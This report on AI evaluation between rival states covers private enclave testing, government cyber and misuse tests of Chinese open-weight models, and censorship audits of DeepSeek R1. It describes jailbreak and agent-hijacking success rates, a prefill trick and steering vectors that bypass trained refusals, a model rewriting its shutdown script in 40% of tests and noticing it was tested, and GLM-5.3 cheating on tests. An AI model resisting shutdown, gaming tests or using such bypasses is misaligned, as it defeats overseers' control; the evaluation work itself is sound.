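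To find a hidden ability, testers usually have to read an answer, change the prompt, add a tool or a little training, and try again many times. If each new program took as long to approve as the one in the 2024 trial, approving a hundred would take about 47 hours of meetings. The testers would also have to see at least some of the answers, because a pass or fail result alone would often not show whether the model lacked the ability or their own program was faulty. A rival that collected many answers could use them for distillation.

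Belland might want to train the Arvian model further on virus research to find the worst it could do. Arvia would want to be sure that the enclave erased the retrained version afterwards, since it might be more dangerous than the original. If Arvia published the weights, Belland could do the same training at home for months without telling anyone.

An AI agent working inside the enclave could do some of the searching for the testers. Both states could inspect the agent beforehand and allow it to report only a verdict, much like the AI inspector that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine. Participants in the AViD workshop saw confidential analysis by AI as a direction for research. Such an agent might make private tests much more thorough, but the two states would have to agree that it was competent and that neither had planted a hidden trigger in it.

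### Private testing compared with publication

| What the rival wants to know | Private test | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model stay below an agreed score? | Yes, if both sides trust the machine and the tasks | Yes, and other countries can repeat the test |
| Is a hosted service running the tested model? | Yes, if the service gives signed answers | Usually, by comparing its answers with those from the weights |
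| What is the worst it can do after further training? | Partly, within agreed limits | Yes, as far as the tester's skill and computing power allow |
| Does it have abilities that nobody thought to test for? | Unlikely to find out | More likely, since many people can look for years |
| Was there anything dangerous in its training data? | Possibly, if the developer lets the verifier run a program on the data | Usually not, because few releases include the data |
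| How capable is a model that the developer will not publish? | Yes, if the developer submits it | No |

Once both states trust the machine that runs the test, private testing is as good as publication for an agreed exam, and they can also use it for models that nobody should publish. Published weights are better for open-ended searches and for convincing countries that took no part in the test. A signed result might satisfy Arvia and Belland while their neighbours still wondered whether the threshold was sensible. If the weights were published, those neighbours could test the model themselves.

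Private testing also depends on continued permission. If somebody finds a better way to draw out dangerous abilities next year, Belland will need Arvia's consent to use it on the old model, and Arvia may refuse or may have deleted the file. It would help if Arvia promised to keep every tested model and allow later tests, and the hash would show whether a stored file was the model originally tested.

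The United States and China would not have to use the same method. American testers can already download leading Chinese models, so private tests of American models could make the exchange more equal without requiring American companies to publish anything. If Washington made the tests conditional on China continuing to release its models, Beijing would also have a reason to do so. However, China would be relying on a machine and an agreed program, while the United States would have the weights themselves, so Chinese officials would probably ask for deeper access than American companies have given any foreign government.

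## What testers have measured from released weights

Private testing between rival states is still mostly a plan, but governments have tested published models for more than a year. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI, the American testing center, published results for at least eight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. These results are the strongest evidence that a government can find out for itself what a rival's released models can do. Some also show how much testers can learn before they have the weights.

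### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking in 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, compares three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, some of them public and others built by CAISI with universities and other federal agencies. The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks.

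CAISI also tested how easily someone could misuse or misdirect the models. When testers used a common trick for getting past refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions unrelated to the user's task. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". The numbers may well be sound, but his claim gave Chinese readers a reason to check them.

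Moonshot published Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it that month and found it the most capable Chinese model so far, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored 93.1% on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 40%, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. In software engineering it scored 56.2%, against 66.7% for Opus 4, by then an older model. So Chinese models looked nearly level with American ones on written exams but not on longer practical tasks, and CAISI found a similar pattern in 2026.

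### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the non-public tests

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. DeepSeek's own results implied that the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The time between a leading model's release and the release of a rival model of equal measured ability is called the capability lag.

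The two estimates differ mainly because they come from different tests. This table gives some of CAISI's scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions, public) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics, public) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software, public) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges, not in DeepSeek's report) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
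| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, seen by few outsiders) | 79% | 63% | 46% |

V4 Pro came within five points of Opus 4.6 on the public tests but was 14 to 17 points behind on the other three, none of which DeepSeek had reported.

A developer's figures can overstate its model's ability without any dishonesty, because the training data may include public exam questions and companies tend to report the tests on which they do well. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them to make V4 Pro look bad. It also got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA Diamond, which suggests it ran the model properly.

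The result that matters most to American officials depends partly on tests that nobody in China can repeat. Chinese scientists have the same weights as CAISI but don't have PortBench, so they have to take the PortBench score on trust.

### How the scoring model works

CAISI combines the results with a method from psychological testing called item response theory, which examiners use to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are. Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

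*p* = σ(θ − δ), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100% as θ rises above δ, and zero as θ falls below it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Its evaluation of V4 Pro used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave each of the five subjects equal weight.

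The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, the difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten.

GPT-5.5 scored 1260 points and V4 Pro scored 800, a difference of 460. The ratio of their odds is therefore 10^(460/400) = 10^1.15, or about 14. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 18. In terms of probabilities, fourteenfold odds mean the following:

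| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

On tasks that V4 Pro nearly always solves, there is hardly any room for GPT-5.5 to do better.

The raw scores show a smaller gap than the combined score does. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the hacking challenges and V4 Pro solved 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving one were about five times as high. On PortBench its odds were about four and a half times as high. Part of the difference arises because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models find easy with tasks that both find hard, and averaging over them shrinks the ratio. But the method behind the combined score also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability at everything, and V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 at repairing software than at hacking. A government that worries mostly about cyberattacks should pay more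 attention to the cyber scores than to the combined score.

### GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers

Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and its cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Z.ai had placed it between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it scored 42% on PortBench, well behind even Opus 4.6 and about the same as V4 Pro.

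CAISI also used ExploitBench, which scores a model on how powerful an attack it builds from each of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57%. A four-month lag can thus mean a very large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 had caught up with the closed models of February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which appeared in April, were a big jump over those.

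GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI used to test refusals, which asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked an agent built on it, a much better result than DeepSeek's models had in 2025.

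### Kimi K3 before the weights were public

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model from 16 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published joint results a week later, before the weights came out. NIST calls the results preliminary and says the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The most serious result in this test is gaining the ability to run any program on the target machine. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none.

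The institutes also put the model in a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. NIST concludes that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if somebody told it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network has no defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

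### GLM-5.3 and the spread of testers

CAISI published an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, on 17 September and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic. In its own tests, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and that simulated attackers got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic's own models resisted the same attackers. The company sells closed models and has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone with the weights can try to reproduce it.

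Others tested GLM-5.3 within weeks. Japan's AI Safety Institute reported on 30 October that it was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026). In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry writes that the research group Epoch AI also placed it at the top of the open-weight models on its cyber index, about level with the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. A government agency, a commercial rival and an independent group therefore all found the model strong, and nobody had to rely on claims by Z.ai or CAISI.

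Their estimates of the lag agree less well, because they measure different things:

| Model | Tester | Subject | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | All five subjects | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | All subjects | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
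| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The British figures come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. The gap had narrowed since 2025, when the institute measured a cyber lag of 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders who already have the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available to everyone. It considers its results on simulated networks weaker evidence than those on short tasks, because it has fewer networks. It also does not know whether open models will match the jump of April 2026 as quickly as they matched earlier progress.

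All these estimates start from the public release of a closed model. The laboratory that built the model may have had it for months by then, so the lag behind the best American models, including unreleased ones, is probably longer.

### What the weights added

CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out 15 days apart, and comparing them is the best available way to see what difference the weights made. With the weights for GLM-5.2, CAISI estimated overall ability from 15 benchmarks and also covered hijacking, safeguards and biology questions. For Kimi K3 it used a hosted model and covered only cyber attacks. It based its estimate of Kimi K3's general cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. But CAISI did not need the weights for its main finding, that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models, and it reported this a week after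 the hosted release, while its report on GLM-5.2 took three weeks.

Having the weights let CAISI control the test conditions. It downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own cloud servers instead of through a service run by Z.ai or another company. CAISI warns that tests through those services could give different results, especially on safeguards. It ran a compressed version because Z.ai appears to use the same version for its own customers, then reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two exams to confirm that the compression had done little harm.

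Keeping the test tasks secret is probably the bigger benefit. Because CAISI runs Chinese models itself, it could test V4 Pro on PortBench in April and GLM-5.2 a few months later without either developer seeing the tasks. AISI also avoided the Chinese developers' own services when it tested open models.

However, none of these published capability tests involved studying a model's internal activity or training it further, the two things that only the weights allow. A hosted model with the provider's filters off could have produced nearly all the same scores, as long as the provider was honest and did not read the questions. American developers already offer CAISI similar access, and it has tested their closed models with the outer filters off to measure the most the models could do. So the American government has not needed published weights to test American models, and it has used Chinese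 weights mainly as a substitute for a cooperative developer. That substitute is important with a rival, because Z.ai or DeepSeek could stop cooperating at any time.

Testers may well do more with the weights in private. AISI has a team whose research requires model weights, and the institute planned to repeat its full set of cyber tests on Kimi K3 after Moonshot published the model.

### Scores as lower bounds

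These scores are best read as lower bounds, partly because CAISI tested every model, Chinese and American, with its trained-in safeguards in place. People who download a model can remove these safeguards, so the version a government should worry about may do better than the one CAISI measured.

This probably made little difference to the cyber scores of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, whose safeguards hardly got in the way. AISI also found that refusals hardly hindered its tests. In biology, CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. A government can therefore learn quite a lot from the published results about whether a Chinese model could help somebody break into a computer, but much less about whether it could help somebody make a virus.

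Scores are also lower when testers do less to draw out a model's abilities. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower in mathematics without a short instruction from Z.ai on how to lay out its answers. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers' scores, probably because it uses different prompts, tools and spending limits. The joint report on Kimi K3 gives GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, about two weeks after CAISI gave it 21%. AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

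Chinese researchers have reached a similar view. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that ordinary tests of a model's answers give only a lower bound on what it could do in the worst case. They want developers to judge the risk by estimating what a well-funded team could get the model to do by altering its weights. Tse works at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and some of his co-authors work at Z.ai, so a company that publishes leading open models has publicly backed this standard. CAISI's published tests do not yet meet the standard.

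Scores can also be too high. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model reached some right answers by cheating in tests by the security company Irregular. A score that includes such answers may count skills the model did not use. Testers need the full record of a run to look for cheating, because the final percentage does not show it. Irregular also saw the model carry out attacks in several stages and, in separate tests, break its instructions.

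### Chinese testers

Concordia AI runs China's first independent platform for monitoring the most serious risks from frontier models. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, when the platform started in 2025 it covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Concordia AI launched a second version in Shanghai in July 2026. By August, the platform's measures of risk had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold, the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported. Concordia AI can access the leading American models only as hosted services.

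In November, Concordia AI published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of a newer version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work but, according to the assessment, had no part in designing the tests and could not change the findings. The testers used an API and had no access to the model's internals. They compared the model with its predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

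Concordia AI found that DeepSeek's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best closed models and the best open ones in every area it tested. The model could help people find and exploit security flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help with practical laboratory problems. In the spring, CAISI had also found DeepSeek behind the leading American models. The two organisations tested different versions, so their results don't exactly confirm each other. Concordia's finding is still somewhat more credible because a Chinese tester reached an unflattering conclusion about a Chinese company that was paying it.

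The study's most useful comparison is between the model with and without guardrails, here meaning extra filters a provider puts around a model. In tests where the model could expect to be shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script to prevent this in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. When testers tried to get past its safety training, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points.

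A foreign government that tested only DeepSeek's guarded service would therefore see a much better-behaved model than the one its own citizens could download and run. The 40% figure may not hold in ordinary use, because Concordia AI often saw signs in the shutdown tests that the model had detected it was being tested. Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported in October on tests by another Chinese group, Fangcun AI, so outside groups now test DeepSeek's models in China as well as abroad.

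DeepSeek published a new risk policy on 3 December, about a week after the Concordia AI study. Before it releases any weights, the company will test the model without its outer filters for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, manipulation and loss of control, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). It will then compare the model in each area with the strongest open model and the leading closed ones. DeepSeek can release a model weaker than the best open model under normal procedures. A model that matches the best open model but not the closed ones needs extra safety measures and an ethics committee's approval. If a model matches the closed leaders in any area, DeepSeek will publish the weights only if its analysis shows a safety margin below the policy's red lines.

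Because of these comparisons, DeepSeek's decision about what to publish depends partly on how far its models' capabilities lag. The company also has a reason to measure that lag accurately, since a score that overstates a model's cyber ability could now delay its release. DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis for the strongest models, and it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. So foreign governments that want to know how it reached a decision will still have to run their own tests on whatever it releases.

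## Testing released models for censorship and politically conditional behaviour

Besides testing what a rival's model can do, a government may want to know how it behaves in ordinary use, including behaviour its developer does not mention. Political censorship in Chinese models is a good test of whether outsiders can find such behaviour, because Chinese law requires the censorship, the companies do not advertise it, and auditors abroad have been looking for it since DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025.

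### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that could incite subversion of state power, endanger national security or undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, according to *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the American security company CrowdStrike.

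*China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line*, by Human Rights in China, describes two ways companies can comply with the measures. They can train the model to give acceptable answers, or they can put keyword filters around the hosted service. Training changes the weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the censorship, while filters stay on the company's servers. The measures cover services for the public in China, so a company could in principle publish an uncensored version for foreigners, but using one model for both audiences is simpler.

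### Matched questions

A matched audit puts the same questions to several models, usually in several languages. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) drew 1,200 questions from Chinese-language news. It put each one to R1 and to OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English, and compared the 7,200 answers.

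Testers need to compare a model with others because it may refuse a prompt for reasons unrelated to politics. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and found that o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful, so most models would refuse them. Naseh and colleagues wanted to find "local" censorship, where one developer's model evades questions that others answer.

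The study took its topics from the news organisation China Digital Times's archive of articles censored on the Chinese internet. It gathered questions on these topics from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any that one of three American models flagged as harmful. It then put the rest to R1 and kept the 10,030 that R1 refused or evaded. In about 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer in praise of China's position, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, instead of refusing. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed almost all of these cases.

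R1 fails on every question in that set because Naseh and colleagues chose only questions that it fails. For a fairer estimate, they had a language model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. On 86 of the topics, R1 censored more than 90% of the questions. The rate was lowest, at 67%, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous economic campaign of the late 1950s.

CAISI instead asks a model politically sensitive questions and calculates the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that its answers agree with. In December 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its score in Chinese was about the same as that of R1-0528, an update of DeepSeek's R1 and the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A flat refusal presumably matches few talking points,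 so a model that Naseh and colleagues would call heavily censored can score low on this measure.

CAISI's first report, in September 2025, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many of the Chinese Communist Party's misleading narratives as American models did. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 12% of the talking points when asked in Chinese and 5% in English, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI added questions before it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, so the scores in the two reports are not comparable.

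CAISI's reports give little support to the claim in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* that CAISI has found ideological alignment deepening with every new Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking was only as censored as a DeepSeek model six months older. CAISI's 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 give no censorship scores, and its joint report on Kimi K3 covers cyberattacks. The evidence of a change between two versions of R1 is better. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that the original sometimes gave stock answers but usually tried to match the depth of non-Chinese models, while R1-0528 often fell back on political slogans.

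Results also differ on how much the language of the question matters. When Naseh and colleagues translated their 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. But *Controlling information in the age of AI*, which tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts, found almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin. The chatbots may have had filters that worked in every language, which would not affect CAISI's tests because CAISI runs Chinese models from their downloaded weights.

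### The downloaded model and the hosted service

To find out whether censorship comes from the model or from a filter, an auditor has to run the weights without the filter. Naseh and colleagues found that R1's censorship persisted when people ran the model privately. They believe R1 was the first open-weight model with this kind of censorship in its weights. CrowdStrike also ran the full R1 model itself and asked it to write code for various organisations. R1 refused 45% of the time when the code was for Falun Gong, a religious movement that Beijing has banned. Since CrowdStrike used no filter, these refusals must come from the weights.

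DeepSeek's hosted service adds a layer of censorship separate from the model's own. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, sent R1 questions on 646 topics through the API in early 2025. The service blocked four with the error message "Content Exists Risk" and returned nothing for eight more. R1 produced no reasoning in these 12 cases, which suggests that something outside the model stopped the response. A foreign government therefore has to test the hosted service as well as the weights to learn what people in China see.

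### The reasoning and the answer

R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and users can read both. Qiu and colleagues took their 646 topics from the China Digital Times archive and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each one. They counted how many of the topic's keywords appeared in the reasoning and how many appeared in the answer. If the reasoning used four keywords and the answer used one, the topic scored 25 out of 100.

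The score was zero on 72 topics (about 11%), meaning that the reasoning dealt with the subject but the answer mentioned none of its keywords. This never happened on 20 comparison topics, such as the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Topics involving the legal system, politics and history showed the most censorship, and science and technology topics showed none.

This rate is far below the one Naseh and colleagues found, partly because Qiu and colleagues used a narrower definition. A stock answer that Taiwan has always been part of China still mentions Taiwan, so it would not score zero.

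Qiu and colleagues also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the general model from which DeepSeek built R1, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers often left out words that appeared in V3's replies, such as "government", "objective" and "transparency". They also used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3's replies did. Both words are common in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, but they are also common in business writing, so this is weak evidence of propaganda. V3 is also an imperfect baseline, because it censored about 13% of the questions Naseh and colleagues asked it.

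The contrast between R1's reasoning and its answers is clearest in CrowdStrike's requests for code. The reasoning sometimes noted that Falun Gong was a sensitive group, then set out a detailed plan for solving the technical problem, often with pieces of the code. R1 then answered with a one-line refusal. Auditors can make this comparison because DeepSeek shows the whole reasoning text. OpenAI gives users of its o1 model only a summary (Cyberey and Evans 2025, *Steering the CensorShip*).

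### Censorship in the model's internal activity

Cyberey and Evans, of the University of Virginia, looked for censorship inside three smaller models that DeepSeek had made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on R1's outputs. On sensitive questions, these models often write a blank line as soon as the reasoning stage opens, which closes it. Cyberey and Evans therefore measured suppression as the probability that a model would write the blank line next minus the probability that it would begin reasoning normally, which gave a score between −1 and 1.

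They then recorded the model's activations, or internal activity, on many prompts and took the difference between the average for high-scoring prompts and the average for low-scoring ones. This difference is a list of numbers called a steering vector, which marks the direction in which the activations shift when the model suppresses its reasoning. The further a new prompt moves the activations in that direction, the more likely the model is to skip its reasoning. Subtracting the vector while the model runs makes it reason again, and adding the vector makes it stop reasoning.

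Cyberey and Evans also compared the models' behaviour on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts and 513 harmful ones:

| Size of distilled model (parameters) | Refused sensitive prompts | Refused harmful prompts | Skipped reasoning on sensitive prompts | Skipped reasoning on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 25% | 7% | 60% | 2% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 23% | 75% | 5% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 26% | 75% | 3% |

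The models refused political questions more often than harmful requests, and they skipped their reasoning almost only on political questions. Ordinary caution would not easily explain this pattern.

Steering can also show that a model has information it normally withholds. One model refused to explain why the Tiananmen Square massacre is a taboo subject, but with the vector subtracted it listed reasons, including government censorship. However, a steered answer may differ from what the model would have said without censorship. When Cyberey and Evans asked about Taiwan, mild steering produced an answer that acknowledged the issue was complex, while strong steering produced one that called Taiwan an independent nation.

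The method has since worked on a much larger model. *White box attacks on the best open weight model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that steering Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cut its share of pro-Party answers from about half to 7%. Steering had much less effect when the questions were in Chinese.

Naseh and colleagues tested the same three distilled models, among others, and found censorship in at most 0.3% of answers. The two teams used different questions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Another possible cause is how the model's output begins. DeepSeek advises users to start the output with the opening of the reasoning stage, so that the model cannot skip that stage. Naseh and colleagues found that full-sized R1 also stopped censoring about 98% of their questions when they began its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeated where necessary. Two honest audits of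 the same file could therefore disagree because one added a few characters to the start of the output.

### Removing the censorship

People who hold the weights can also train the censorship out. The American search company Perplexity picked about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and retrained R1 into R1-1776, which answered all 10,030 questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected.

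Retraining can stop a model from evading a question without giving it the right answer. Naseh and colleagues had two OpenAI models compare the retrained model's answers for accuracy with those the original R1 gave when prompted to reason. One judge preferred the original's answers 58% of the time and the other 62.5%. In one case the retrained model wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests.

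Censorship does not always pass to models that developers train on a Chinese model's outputs. CTGT, a company in San Francisco, trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and tested both on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that did not mention it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed they existed. CTGT tested only one pair of models and did not establish why the censorship did not carry over.

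An experiment by Naseh and colleagues suggests one reason. They trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan and began to censor other Chinese topics. Its scores in mathematics and science hardly changed. So a new model probably inherits censorship only if its training data includes censored answers. CTGT designed its model for financial work, so its training data may have included few or none.

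Developers who build directly on the Chinese weights seem to have more trouble. The Swedish government's Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that these developers consistently struggled to remove what the Chinese Communist Party calls the "guidance of public opinion". Refusals are easier to find and remove than a slant in answers that look complete.

### Politically sensitive words and insecure code

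The audits so far looked for censorship where it was expected, but CrowdStrike tested whether political words could change how R1 did an unrelated task, writing code. It wrote 50 programming tasks and added a phrase to the instructions saying whom the code was for, such as a financial institution or a cybersecurity company. Some phrases also mentioned a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike tested 121 variations, including the plain instruction, and ran every task five times with each, which made 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model checked the code for security flaws. On a sample of 85 programs that a person had also checked, it identified insecure code correctly 91% of the time.

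CrowdStrike reports that R1 wrote significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet, although the phrases had nothing to do with the tasks. Serious flaws appeared in 19% of its programs when no phrase was added, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. In a separate test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a website for a Uyghur community group. R1 built a working site with no real login check, so anyone could open the administrators' page. Its sites for a football fan club had milder faults.

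The evidence for this result is weaker than the headlines suggested. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike selected its most striking figure, because it published the rate for the Tibetan control system but not for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet. Each variation had 250 programs, so a 27.2% rate means 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. The largest of 120 differences usually overstates the true effect, because it is often the largest partly by chance. The full set of rates would show whether politically sensitive phrases, as a group, led to more flawed programs than harmless phrases did.

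If the effect is real, DeepSeek might have trained R1 to sabotage code for certain groups, but CrowdStrike thinks this unlikely. It favours emergent misalignment as the explanation, in which training a model to behave a certain way on a narrow subject changes its behaviour elsewhere. Training R1 to follow the Party line may have taught it to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with bad things, so that it responds badly whenever they come up. Another possibility is that R1 writes worse code for any group that its training text mostly condemns. CrowdStrike also tried prompts naming the Islamic State, which could help separate these explanations, but did not publish the rate for them.

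Anyone with the weights can test CrowdStrike's explanation further by removing R1's censorship through steering or retraining. If R1's code for Uyghur groups then became as secure as its other code, that would support the explanation. CrowdStrike found that a distilled model based on Meta's Llama often showed stronger effects than R1. Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the same model, which suggests that insecure code and evasive answers may have different causes.

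CrowdStrike succeeded partly because the sensitive words were easy to guess. A developer who deliberately planted a trigger would presumably choose a less obvious one.

### State direction or training text

A model could repeat the Party's positions even if nobody told its developer to make it do so. Censors have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on Chinese text learns from what they left. This would explain why Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with the Party much more in Chinese than in English. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking site, describes a similar pattern in an audit of DeepSeek, which answered questions about the war in Ukraine largely accurately in English and Ukrainian but endorsed Kremlin positions in several of its Russian answers. The most likely source of those answers is Russian training text.

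General training text probably does not explain R1's stock answers, however. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, so both models learned from the same general text, yet V3 censored only about 13% of the questions that Naseh and colleagues had collected from R1's failures. Choosing questions that way exaggerates the gap, but R1 also censored most of their new questions. The difference must come largely from the later stages of training, which DeepSeek controlled. R1's habit of ending its reasoning immediately also looks like a product of that later training, since ordinary web pages contain no such pattern.

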